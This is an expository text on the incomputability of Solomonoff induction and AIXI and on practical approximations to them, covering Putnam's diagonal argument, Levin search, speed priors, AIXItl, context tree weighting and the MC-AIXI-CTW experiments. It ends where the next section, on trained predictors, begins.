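In the earlier example with four programs, three were consistent with the record 0101. Their weights were in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1, and their vote gave a probability of 0.9 that the next bit would be 0. A fifth program, 4 bits long, would have a weight of 16 on the same scale. It prints 0101, searches for a counterexample to some unproven conjecture about whole numbers, and prints 1s forever if it finds one.

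If we ran the programs one after another, we might never get past one that was stuck. So we alternate between them, running one step of the first program, then one step of each of the first two, then one step of each of the first three, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

Early in the search, the 4-bit program hasn't printed the whole record, so its weight doesn't count and the estimate for a 0 is 9/10. Once it has printed 0101, the total weight is 26, and the estimates are 9/26 (about 0.35) for a 0 and 1/26 (about 0.04) for a 1. If the program finds a counterexample a year later and prints a 1, the estimate for a 1 rises to 17/26 (about 0.65), and the guess changes from 0 to 1. If there is no counterexample, 16/26 of the weight never goes to either bit. While the program is running, we can't tell which will happen.

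The probability of the record itself, M(x), is easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe a running total that grows by 2⁻ⁿ each time a program of n bits finishes printing x. The total never falls and approaches M(x), but we can never rule out further additions. A quantity that some program can approximate from below like this is called lower semicomputable.

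A prediction is a ratio, M(x0)/M(x), and the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator keep rising. The estimate for a 0 fell from 0.9 to 0.35 when the denominator grew, and a slow program that printed 01010 would push it up again. Still, the estimates eventually converge to the right value. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces estimates that converge to it, even if they move in both directions and the program never indicates when they are close. We can stop such a program at any time and use its latest estimate, which will be close to the right value if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

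### Putnam's diagonal argument

A cleverer method might seem able to learn everything the vote learns without the endless search. Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap rules this out.

Putnam thought that an adequate inductive method should eventually detect any computable pattern, such as a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists could establish such a law if it were true, so a formal account of their methods had to allow for it. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap wanted to cover only laws under which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam also required, roughly, that the method be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

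No predictor can meet both requirements. In Sterkenburg's short version of the proof, we take any computable predictor and construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Calculate the probabilities that the predictor gives to 0 and 1 as the first bit, and write down a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. There must be one, because the two probabilities sum to 1.
2. Calculate its probabilities for the next bit, given the bits written so far, and again write down one whose probability is at most 1/2.
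3. Repeat the previous step forever.

The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and make each choice. But the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. (If we can calculate the probabilities only approximately, we can choose a bit whose probability is below 0.51, which is enough for the same conclusion.)

For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits. This probability starts at 1/2, a tie, so we may write a 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we write a 1, the less likely bit, which brings it back to 1/2. If we write a 0 at every tie, the sequence is 010101..., a pattern any person would notice. We could add a hypothesis for alternating sequences to the predictor, but another sequence would defeat the improved predictor.

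The proof also shows that no program can compute the vote's predictions. If one could, we could write a program, perhaps 1,000 bits long, that prints the sequence defeating the vote. The vote would lose at least one bit at every step, so it would lose at least 1,001 bits in 1,001 steps. But by domination, it can lose at most 1,000 bits (plus a constant that depends on the machine) on a sequence that a 1,000-bit program prints.

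Because the vote is not computable, no program can compute error bounds that hold at every stage of the search and shrink to zero, where the error is the distance from the true prediction. If one could, we could compute the vote to any desired accuracy by running the search until the bound was small enough.

Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument by relying on theories that people propose. In his hypothetico-deductive method, a scientist accepts the earliest proposed hypothesis that is consistent with the data, so she will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg replies that Bayesians can say the same about a vote with an open list of hypotheses. Once we specify a computable procedure for proposing hypotheses, Putnam's method is also a computable predictor, so some sequence defeats it, and the hypothesis describing that sequence is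 never proposed.

### Powerful predictors are complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself. He considers predictors that guess one bit at a time, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many errors on it. A program can print the sequence that always does the opposite of what a predictor p guesses using only p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c doesn't depend on p.

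Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that p fails to learn must then have complexity greater than n, so K(p) must be more than n − c. A predictor that learns all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data. The result also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a predicted bit adds almost no running time.

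A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if the sequence starts with a million random bits. But it fails on an endless run of 1s, and every other simple predictor also fails on some simple sequence.

Legg's limit is nearly exact, because a predictor with complexity only slightly above n is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, and build h into the predictor. To guess bit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the sequence so far and uses that program's next bit as its guess. Once k is large enough, every program that eventually stops printing does so before bit k + 1, so the h programs that reach that bit are the ones that print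 forever.

For n = 100, writing down h takes at most about 114 bits. The predictor needs these bits to determine when it can stop waiting, because the halting problem prevents it from working this out itself. If a program could calculate h from n, the predictor would need only n, which takes far fewer than n bits to write when n is large, and Legg's theorem would be false.

Some computable predictors learn every sequence up to a million bits of complexity, but none of them is short. Legg adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

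### Levin's way round the argument

Putnam's construction requires a predictor that always produces an output. Levin avoided it by allowing programs that may never produce one, and the same idea works in a simpler case.

Suppose a program could list all the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, ... on whole numbers that some program computes without ever getting stuck. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, so it should be on the list, but it differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on. So no program can produce this list. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that get stuck on some inputs. The program that runs the nth program on n and adds 1 is then on the list at some number k. On input k it would have to print one more than its own answer, but this causes no contradiction because it never finishes.

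Levin did the same for probabilities. His class contains every distribution that a machine can produce from coin tosses, including machines that may stop printing. These distributions are lower semicomputable. Those whose probabilities sum to less than 1 are called semimeasures, and the missing probability is the chance that the machine prints the record and then nothing more.

The class would lose its advantage if the probabilities always had to sum to 1. A lower bound on one probability would then give an upper bound on the other. For example, if the first bit has at least a 0.62 probability of being 0 and at least a 0.37 probability of being 1, the probability of a 0 must lie between 0.62 and 0.63. As the lower bounds rose, this range would shrink toward zero width, so every lower semicomputable distribution would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply again.

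If probabilities may sum to less than one, a program can list every semimeasure in the class, and a mixture of them all also belongs to the class. M is such a mixture, so it dominates every semimeasure in the class, meaning that for each one, M assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that semimeasure assigns.

One can also rescale the predictions so that they sum to 1, as Solomonoff did. The rescaled predictions remain limit computable, and Leike and Hutter note that they are just as good. Another possible remedy is to count only the programs that print forever. But a program may stop after printing any number of bits, and on some universal machines the resulting probabilities aren't even limit computable.

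### A second diagonal argument

Levin's approach makes M(x) lower semicomputable, but a predictor needs the probability of the next bit given the record. Leike and Hutter proved that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gave a simpler proof.

Suppose some program could compute rising lower bounds that converge to the vote's predicted probabilities. Putnam's construction wouldn't work here, because it has to establish that a probability is at most 1/2, and a lower bound of 0.4 may still rise past 1/2. Sterkenburg therefore waits for a probability to exceed 1/2, which a rising lower bound can confirm.

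The construction starts with a run of 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so the vote learns to predict it and, after enough 1s, must give another 1 a probability above 1/2. To find a long enough run, we calculate lower bounds on this probability in parallel for runs of every length until one bound passes 1/2. We write down that run, followed by a 0.

These bits followed by endless 1s also form a computable sequence, so the same search will succeed again. We add the new run of 1s and another 0, and repeat this forever. The result might begin 1110111110.

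Every search ends, so the sequence is computable. But just before each of its infinitely many 0s, the vote assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1. The vote's predictions therefore never converge on this sequence, although the vote is supposed to learn every computable sequence. So its predictions can't be lower semicomputable, and we can say at most that they are limit computable.

If we accept all limit computable predictors as possible methods, Putnam's original argument also shows that none of them is universal for this class. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts, his construction produces a limit computable sequence that defeats any given limit computable predictor. Stronger oracles lead to the same result, so no level of this hierarchy contains a universal predictor for that level.

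### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI has to compare actions as well as predict. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then build an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates.

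AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from that policy falls towards zero. But the environment is one of its hypotheses and fits everything observed so far. If the environment has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected value of deviating is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (on a scale from 0 to 1). Once the expected value of its own policy falls below this, that policy is no longer optimal, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

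Ties are a further problem for choosing the exact best action. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.6. The estimates of their values can keep overtaking each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so the action that looks best may never settle. Either action is equally good, but the agent might calculate forever without establishing that their values are equal.

An agent that tolerates a small loss can avoid this problem. For example, it could change its choice only when another action's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the choice stops changing, and the chosen action is within about 0.01 of the best. Leike and Hutter prove that for any fixed margin, there is a limit computable policy whose value always stays within that margin of AIXI's. The margin can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

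This result required changing how the agent counts rewards. The original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI ignores rewards in histories that end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward, the original agent chooses the second. On some universal machines, even near-optimal versions of this agent are not limit computable.

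Leike and Hutter's revised agent counts every reward it receives, so it takes the reward of 1. Because rewards are never negative, the expected total never falls as the agent looks further ahead, so it can be approximated from below. Dividing this total by the probability of the history gives a limit computable value.

In the later paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) state that exact AIXI is not limit computable. For the original definition, this follows from the result about near-optimal versions, at least on some machines. The argument is less complete for the revised definition. They construct an environment in which the optimal policy is not limit computable if it must always break ties in favour of the same action, but their lower bound for AIXI itself is too weak to rule out limit computability.

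When an agent already knows its environment, a program can calculate a policy within any chosen margin of the best, provided that the environment and the discounting are computable and the environment never ends. The calculation is finite because rewards far enough in the future are negligible. The incomputability of near-optimal AIXI therefore comes from weighing all the environments it might be in.

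### A compromise or a failure

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it. Near-optimal AIXI and Solomonoff's predictions both meet this standard. The ideal is therefore arguably the best available compromise, since it learns every computable source and goes only a little beyond what a computer can do.

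Sterkenburg rejects this defence. Anyone who uses the vote has to stop the search at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, as in every bounded version that people can run, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that the predictor never learns. If no computable rule decides, nobody can carry out the method.

Sterkenburg also argues that Levin's more complicated definition gains little once we stop insisting on computability. A mixture of only the computable distributions, which Solomonoff described in 1964, also learns every computable source. Its probabilities sum to 1, and it assumes only that the source is computable. Levin's version assumes that the data come from a machine that might stop at any moment, which is harder to interpret. Some researchers interpret the missing probability in Levin's version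 as the chance that the world ends, but Sterkenburg points out that ordinary symbols in the sequence could represent such an ending.

In his view, the supposed compromise could equally be said to fail both of Putnam's requirements, since its predictions aren't computable and it covers more sources than Putnam asked for. He had already concluded in his dissertation, *Universal prediction* (2018), that the definition can't be interpreted as a universal prediction method, and he now concludes that no such method can exist.

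If a method has to be something a person or a computer can carry out, Putnam's proof shows that Sterkenburg is right. Limit computability guarantees only that, for any particular record and any tolerance, the estimate will stay within that tolerance of the vote's prediction after a finite amount of searching. No program can calculate a sufficient amount for every record, because we could use such a program to compute the vote.

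## Approximation by limits on time, length and hypotheses

The two main ways to shorten Solomonoff's search on a real computer are to limit how long each program may run and to replace the list of all programs with a much smaller family, as ordinary Bayesian agents do. Time limits keep every program as a candidate and preserve broad guarantees, but computation time still grows exponentially with program length. An agent that uses a small family can run on a desktop computer, but it learns only what the family can express.

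### Levin search

In 1973 Levin described a way to divide computing time among programs. It suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where we can multiply the factors to confirm them. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introductory guide, starts with two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time the faster one would take alone. Levin search does this with all programs, giving each n-bit program a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the time.

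*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that runs one program at a time. It works in rounds with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and in each round a program of n bits gets 2⁻ⁿ of the budget. A 20-bit program that solves the problem in 1,000 steps gets enough time when the budget reaches 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, because its share is then 1,024 steps. By Kraft's inequality, the programs' shares never add up to more than the round's budget, so all the earlier rounds together add at most about another billion steps.

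The slowdown depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. If the 20-bit program factors numbers of n digits in n³ steps, Levin search also needs a number of steps proportional to n³, plus time for checking, even though nobody knows which program is the good one. But the constant is enormous. On a machine that runs a billion steps per second, finding a program that needs 1,000 steps takes about a second if the program is 20 bits long, about two weeks if it is 40 bits long, and about 37,000 years if it is 60 bits long, which is less than eight characters of text.

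For prediction, the problem is to find a program that prints the record, and we check a candidate by comparing its output with the record. The search then favours programs with a low value of

length in bits + log₂(running time)

This is the best-program rule with a penalty for slowness. The 20-bit program with 1,000 steps scores about 30. Any program that has run for more than 2³⁰ steps must score above 30, so we can drop it without waiting to see whether it halts. The lowest score for a given record is therefore computable, unlike the length of the shortest program.

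The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made Levin search more practical, in part by reusing pieces of earlier solutions. Suppose a 40-bit solution consists of 15 new bits and a 25-bit routine that the search found for an easier problem. Giving the routine a 5-bit name in the language shortens the solution to 20 bits and makes the search about a million times faster. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* treats Levin search as an inspiration for such methods, which search a limited space of programs with a much smaller slowdown.

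Hutter dealt with the large constant factor on the running time in a different way in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm removes it by also searching for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and giving only one fast program a substantial share of the computation. But the search for proofs takes time too, and the method can't benefit from a fast program that nobody can prove correct.

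### Speed priors

Levin search returns one program. A speed prior instead lets all programs vote but gives slow ones less weight. Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler variant:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

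Under the universal prior, a 20-bit program that takes 10,000 steps has 32 times the weight of a 25-bit program that takes 50 steps. Under this speed prior, the 25-bit program has about six times the weight of the 20-bit one.

The formula also limits how much an unfinished program can add to a probability. In the earlier example, a 4-bit program printed 0101 and then searched for a counterexample to a conjecture. Under the universal prior, this program has 16/26 of the weight, all of which might go to a 1 at any time. Under the speed prior, if the program hasn't printed its next bit after a million steps, it can never contribute more than 1/16,000,000 to the probability of the extended record. "Repeat 01", with 5 bits and perhaps 20 steps, contributes 1/640, which is 25,000 times as much. All programs that need more than a million steps together contribute at most a millionth. We can therefore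 stop running programs at that point and know how far off the result may be, which is impossible under the universal prior.

The guarantee covers sources that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n², so the speed prior's total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. For a million-bit record, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's vote. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the predictor makes at most 140 errors.

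Filan and colleagues extend the result to sources that involve chance, provided that a program can calculate their probabilities in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. Over n steps, the extra errors compared with a predictor that knows the source then grow no faster than roughly the square root of n log n, so the average extra error per step approaches zero.

But the speed prior still takes far too long to compute. By Putnam's construction, no polynomial-time program can even approximate it. The sequence that defeats such a program would take only polynomial time to write, and the speed prior is guaranteed to make few errors on such sequences. The number of steps in the best method that Filan and colleagues give grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of an exponential. This is mainly because there are so many long programs. There can be 2ᵏ programs of k bits, each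 with a weight of up to 2⁻ᵏ/k, so together they may contribute as much as 1/k. The probability of an n-bit record can be as small as about 2⁻ⁿ, and to calculate it accurately we may have to try programs of roughly 2ⁿ bits. For a record of ten bits, this means programs of about a thousand bits.

Schmidhuber's original prior is easier to compute because it penalises length twice. Up to a constant factor, a program's weight is 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, so the contribution of long programs falls exponentially with their length. Filan and colleagues show that a program can approximate this prior in exponential time, or in polynomial time if the record comes from a polynomial-time program.

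The double penalty weakens the guarantee for sequences that involve chance. A program that copies random input needs one more bit for each coin toss, but the prior penalizes it for two. The bound therefore allows a loss of two bits per toss, while assigning probability 1/2 to each outcome loses only one. Filan and colleagues prove that predictions based on Schmidhuber's prior make few errors on deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, but they suspect that no similar result holds for random sources.

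In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time and predicts every source whose program size and running time fall within limits the user fixes in advance. If the user allows n² steps and the source needs n³, the guarantee no longer applies. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues doesn't require the user to choose limits, but no polynomial-time program can compute it.

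### AIXItl

An agent with limited computing time might use AIXI's formula but consider only environment programs that have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, this agent needs about 2ˡ times as long as a brute-force planner that already knows the environment. In chess, it outperforms only players that examine every line of play within the time limit, which play very poorly.

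Hutter's AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Before each action, it runs every policy program of up to l bits for up to t computation steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

AIXItl could choose a bad program that overstated its expected reward, so it admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed the true expected reward. No program can compute that reward exactly, but a program can approximate the best achievable value from below, as with M(x). It can run the approximation for a fixed time and report the total so far, which is never too high. Longer runs give estimates as close to the best value as we like, so for large enough l and t, AIXItl has good programs to choose from.

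All the programs receive the real history, including actions that other programs chose. A program that would have acted differently in the past remains a candidate, because it may have the best plan later.

The computation time per step is about t × 2ˡ, as Hutter stated in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. If l is 100 bits and t is one second per program, a billion computers working in parallel would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

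Because AIXItl relies on proofs, it will choose a mediocre policy over an excellent one if the mediocre policy has a higher provable lower bound on its reward. The estimates also refer to the universal mixture, so AIXItl depends on the choice of machine, as AIXI does.

### Sampling programs

We can sample programs at random instead of running them all. Choosing each bit by a coin toss makes the samples follow the universal prior. We run each program for a limited time, discard those that don't print the record, and count how many of the rest print a 0 next. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, cite a 2008 algorithm by Sergey Pankov that approximates Solomonoff's prior by sampling programs in this way, as part of an agent with limited resources.

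Most random programs are useless because they don't print the record x. The probability that one does is M(x), so if M(x) is 2⁻³⁰, we need about a billion draws for each success. Estimating the probability of the next bit to within about 0.05 takes a hundred successes, or about 100 billion draws. Records that involve chance need many more draws, because each coin toss in the record halves the success rate. A sampler can avoid this by drawing probabilistic hypotheses and weighting each one by the probability it gives to the record, but it still has to find good hypotheses by luck.

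Schmidhuber's related method also draws each program's maximum running time at random, which favours fast programs, as a speed prior does. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that such methods did better than traditional ones on toy problems.

### The ordinary Bayesian agent

The agent from the first section that weighed "fair coin" against "two-headed coin" already used the same procedure as Solomonoff's vote. If ℳ is a list of hypotheses and w(ρ) is the starting weight of hypothesis ρ, the agent predicts with

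ξ(x) = the sum of w(ρ) × ρ(x) over all ρ in ℳ

The mixture over ℳ is Solomonoff's formula if ℳ contains everything that a universal machine can produce from random input. If ℳ is a short list, a computer can calculate the sum exactly, in time proportional to the number of hypotheses. Bayes' rule still applies, and so does domination, which means that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any ρ on the list by at most log₂(1/w(ρ)) bits. In this sense, an ordinary Bayesian agent approximates the ideal by applying the same rule to fewer hypotheses.

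The guarantee about the true source doesn't carry over, because the source μ may not be on the list. Veness and colleagues give the bound for this case. For any ρ on the list,

log(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = log(μ(x)/ρ(x)) + log(ρ(x)/ξ(x))

By domination, the last term is at most log(1/w(ρ)). If we average over the sequences that μ might produce and compare log loss with squared error as before, we get

expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w(ρ)) + D(μ‖ρ)

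where D(μ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from using ρ instead of μ. The first term is a fixed cost of finding ρ among its rivals. The second is the cost of ρ's own mistakes, and it usually keeps growing with the record.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the agent's list contains only a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.9, with equal weights. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are more than four trillion to one in favour of the fair coin. The agent is practically certain of a false hypothesis, and more data will not correct this. The fair coin's divergence from the truth is about 0.02 per toss, so the bound on total squared error after 1,000 tosses is about 0.7 + 20.1 = 20.8. The actual total is about 20, because each prediction is off by 0.1 for both heads and tails.

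The agent may also never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose the coin is fair and the list contains only two coins, which land heads with probability 1/4 and 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favour of the second coin, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, then after ten more heads than tails they are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one, for the second coin. With probability 1, tails will at some point lead by ten, which makes the odds equally extreme for the first coin, and the agent will swing between the two forever. An agent that gives a hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.9999 may therefore have learned only that the others on its list fit the data so far less well.

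The bound is still useful for testing the list. If the mixture keeps predicting badly, no hypothesis on the list with a reasonable weight can be close to the truth, and the agent's designer should look for a larger list.

AIXI's policy isn't lower semicomputable, so an environment that contains other AIXI agents may fall outside even the universal mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the mixture's predictions then need not converge to the true probabilities.

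A larger family often costs little. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, a variant of Laplace's rule of succession, is a weighted vote of coins with every possible bias. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another 1 the probability

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

Over n tosses, it loses at most about ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than a predictor that knows the coin's bias, which is about 6 bits for 1,000 tosses. Over the same 1,000 tosses, the agent with only the 0.5 and 0.9 coins can expect to lose about 30 bits more than that predictor.

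### Context tree weighting

The estimator treats every sequence as independent tosses of one coin, so it can't learn that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1. It can learn this if it keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Context tree weighting, a data compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, takes a weighted average of the predictions from all the ways of splitting the counts by the most recent bits, up to a maximum number of bits called the depth.

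At depth 1 there are two models, each starting with half the weight. One keeps a single pair of counts regardless of the previous bit, and the other keeps a separate pair for each value of that bit. Suppose the data are 01010101, preceded by a 1.

The model that ignores the last bit gives the eight bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16. Their product is about 0.00107.

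The other model groups the bits by the bit that precedes them. The four bits that follow a 1 are all 0, and the four that follow a 0 are all 1. The estimator gives the four bits in each group probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, whose product is about 0.273. The probability of all eight bits is the square of that product, about 0.0748.

This is exactly 70 times the first model's probability, so the model that looks at the last bit now has 70/71 of the weight, or about 98.6%. The last bit was a 1, and a 0 has followed every earlier 1, so this model gives another 0 a probability of 4.5/5 = 0.9. The other model gives it 0.5. The vote is

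(70 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 71 ≈ 0.89

At greater depths, a model may use more past bits in some contexts than in others. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit was 0, and the last three if it was 1. Each model is a tree whose branches follow the recent bits backwards. There are 2 trees of depth up to 1, 5 of depth up to 2, 26 of depth up to 3, and more than 200 billion of depth up to 6. A tree's starting weight is 2^(-L), where L is the length of its description in bits. The description has one bit for each node except the leaves at maximum depth. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, as longer programs do under the universal prior.

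The method never lists the trees. It stores one large tree with a pair of counts at every node, and calculates a weighted probability P_w for each node from the bottom up:

P_w = ½ × (the estimator's probability if we stop here) + ½ × (P_w of the 0 branch) × (P_w of the 1 branch)

At the deepest nodes, P_w is the estimator's probability. Each branch's P_w is a sum over all the subtrees below it, so multiplying the two sums covers every combination of a left subtree and a right subtree. (Likewise, (a + b) × (c + d) is the sum of four products but needs only one multiplication.) The value at the root is therefore the exact weighted sum of all the trees' probabilities. In the depth-1 example, it is ½ × 0.00107 + ½ × 0.0748, or about 0.038.

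Each new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a leaf. At depth 6, the method updates seven nodes and combines the predictions of more than 200 billion trees. The computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of trees grows doubly exponentially.

At any depth, the family still cannot capture some simple patterns, because they depend on bits further back. In the sequence 00110011..., 0 and 1 are equally common after a 0 and after a 1, so at depth 1 the vote's probabilities stay near one half however long the sequence runs. At depth 2, the vote learns the pattern quickly, because each pair of bits determines the next bit.

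### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues combined context tree weighting with a sampling method for planning, and called the result the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The agent represents actions, observations and rewards as bits. It keeps one context tree for each bit of the percept, and each tree can use recent actions and percepts. For noughts and crosses, the percept has 18 bits for the board and 3 for the reward, so the agent uses 21 trees.

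AIXI's formula considers every possible future up to its horizon, which is too many to compute. The agent instead simulates between 250 and 25,000 futures before each action, depending on the task. In each simulation, it chooses actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, and draws the percepts from the mixture's predictions. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the agent chooses actions at random from there to the horizon. It then updates the running average for each action along the way with the total reward. With enough simulations, these averages converge to the values that AIXI's formula would give if the trees were its only hypotheses.

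The agent learned eight small tasks without knowing their rules. In one, called Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door with the gold gives 10, and opening the other gives −100. If the agent listens once, the expected reward from opening the door that seems safe is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, it is about +6.7, so the agent should listen at least twice. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it opens a door.

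The table gives the experience and search time the agent needed to reach near-optimal results. It also compares the agent's average reward per step with that of a simpler planner, which tries each first action and then simulates only random actions.

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Full planner | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
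| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent played about as well as possible. But it needed five million steps to learn a game with three cards and two actions. The full planner made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues suggest that most of their tasks depended more on learning the rules than on planning several steps ahead.

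Veness and colleagues also tested two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and their own agent matched or beat both on every task where they could compare them. They wrote their own version of U-Tree, because no public one existed, and tuned it separately for each task. The earlier agent BLHT also used trees of recent symbols, but predicted from the single most probable tree. They preferred a mixture of trees because it has a much stronger convergence guarantee.

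The hardest test was a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. But it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its results were still improving with more experience and more search.

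One of the two main limitations that Veness and colleagues name is the family of trees. The agent does badly if no tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and they considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. More computing time improves the planning but adds no hypotheses at a fixed depth, so the agent doesn't approach AIXI as computers get faster.

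The second limitation is exploration. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when the information is worth the reward it may give up, but working this out would require the agent to plan much further ahead than its limited computation allowed. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random on a share of steps that shrank over time. In noughts and crosses, it still acted at random on about 60% of steps after half a million steps. They turned off the random actions when they measured its performance.

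For environments that always follow the same rule and depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, the mixture's total squared error grows only with the logarithm of time. Veness and colleagues argue that if the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward approaches the best possible. They admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous, because their estimators involve uncountably many possible biases and the theorem covers only countable lists.

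### Later agents

Several later projects enlarged the family of hypotheses. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the recent bits in the context trees with yes-or-no questions about the whole history. In an epidemic, for example, a question might be whether more than a tenth of the population has ever been infected. The answer can depend on events from long ago, which a tree of recent bits would not include unless it were very deep.

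Context tree weighting works with these questions as it does with bits, but there may be thousands of questions, and using them all would be too slow. Yang-Zhao and colleagues first select the questions that help predict rewards. They take random subsets of questions, remove from each subset those that make no difference to the prediction, and keep the questions that remain most often. They lower the threshold for rare rewards so that the selection doesn't ignore important ones. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks and call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time.

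The selection happens once, before the agent builds its model, so the agent can't use a question whose value becomes clear only later. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) extends the design to let the agent take in new knowledge as it runs. In both versions, someone has to supply questions that suit the task.

Twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem whether anyone could build a good practical approximation of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still lists practical approximations as a key area of interest. Genewein and colleagues expect scores on the Legg–Hutter measure to improve continuously with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. For agents built on context trees, the right algorithm would also have to add new hypotheses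 as computing power grows.

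## Trained predictors as approximations, and what their errors cost

Context tree weighting computes an exact weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions, but only for a small family of hypotheses. A neural network can learn to approximate such an average over a much larger family if it is trained to predict the next symbol in many sequences from many sources. It doesn't need to be given the hypotheses or Bayes' rule. The approximation can be excellent on average and still be useless in a rare environment.

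### Learning the vote from examples

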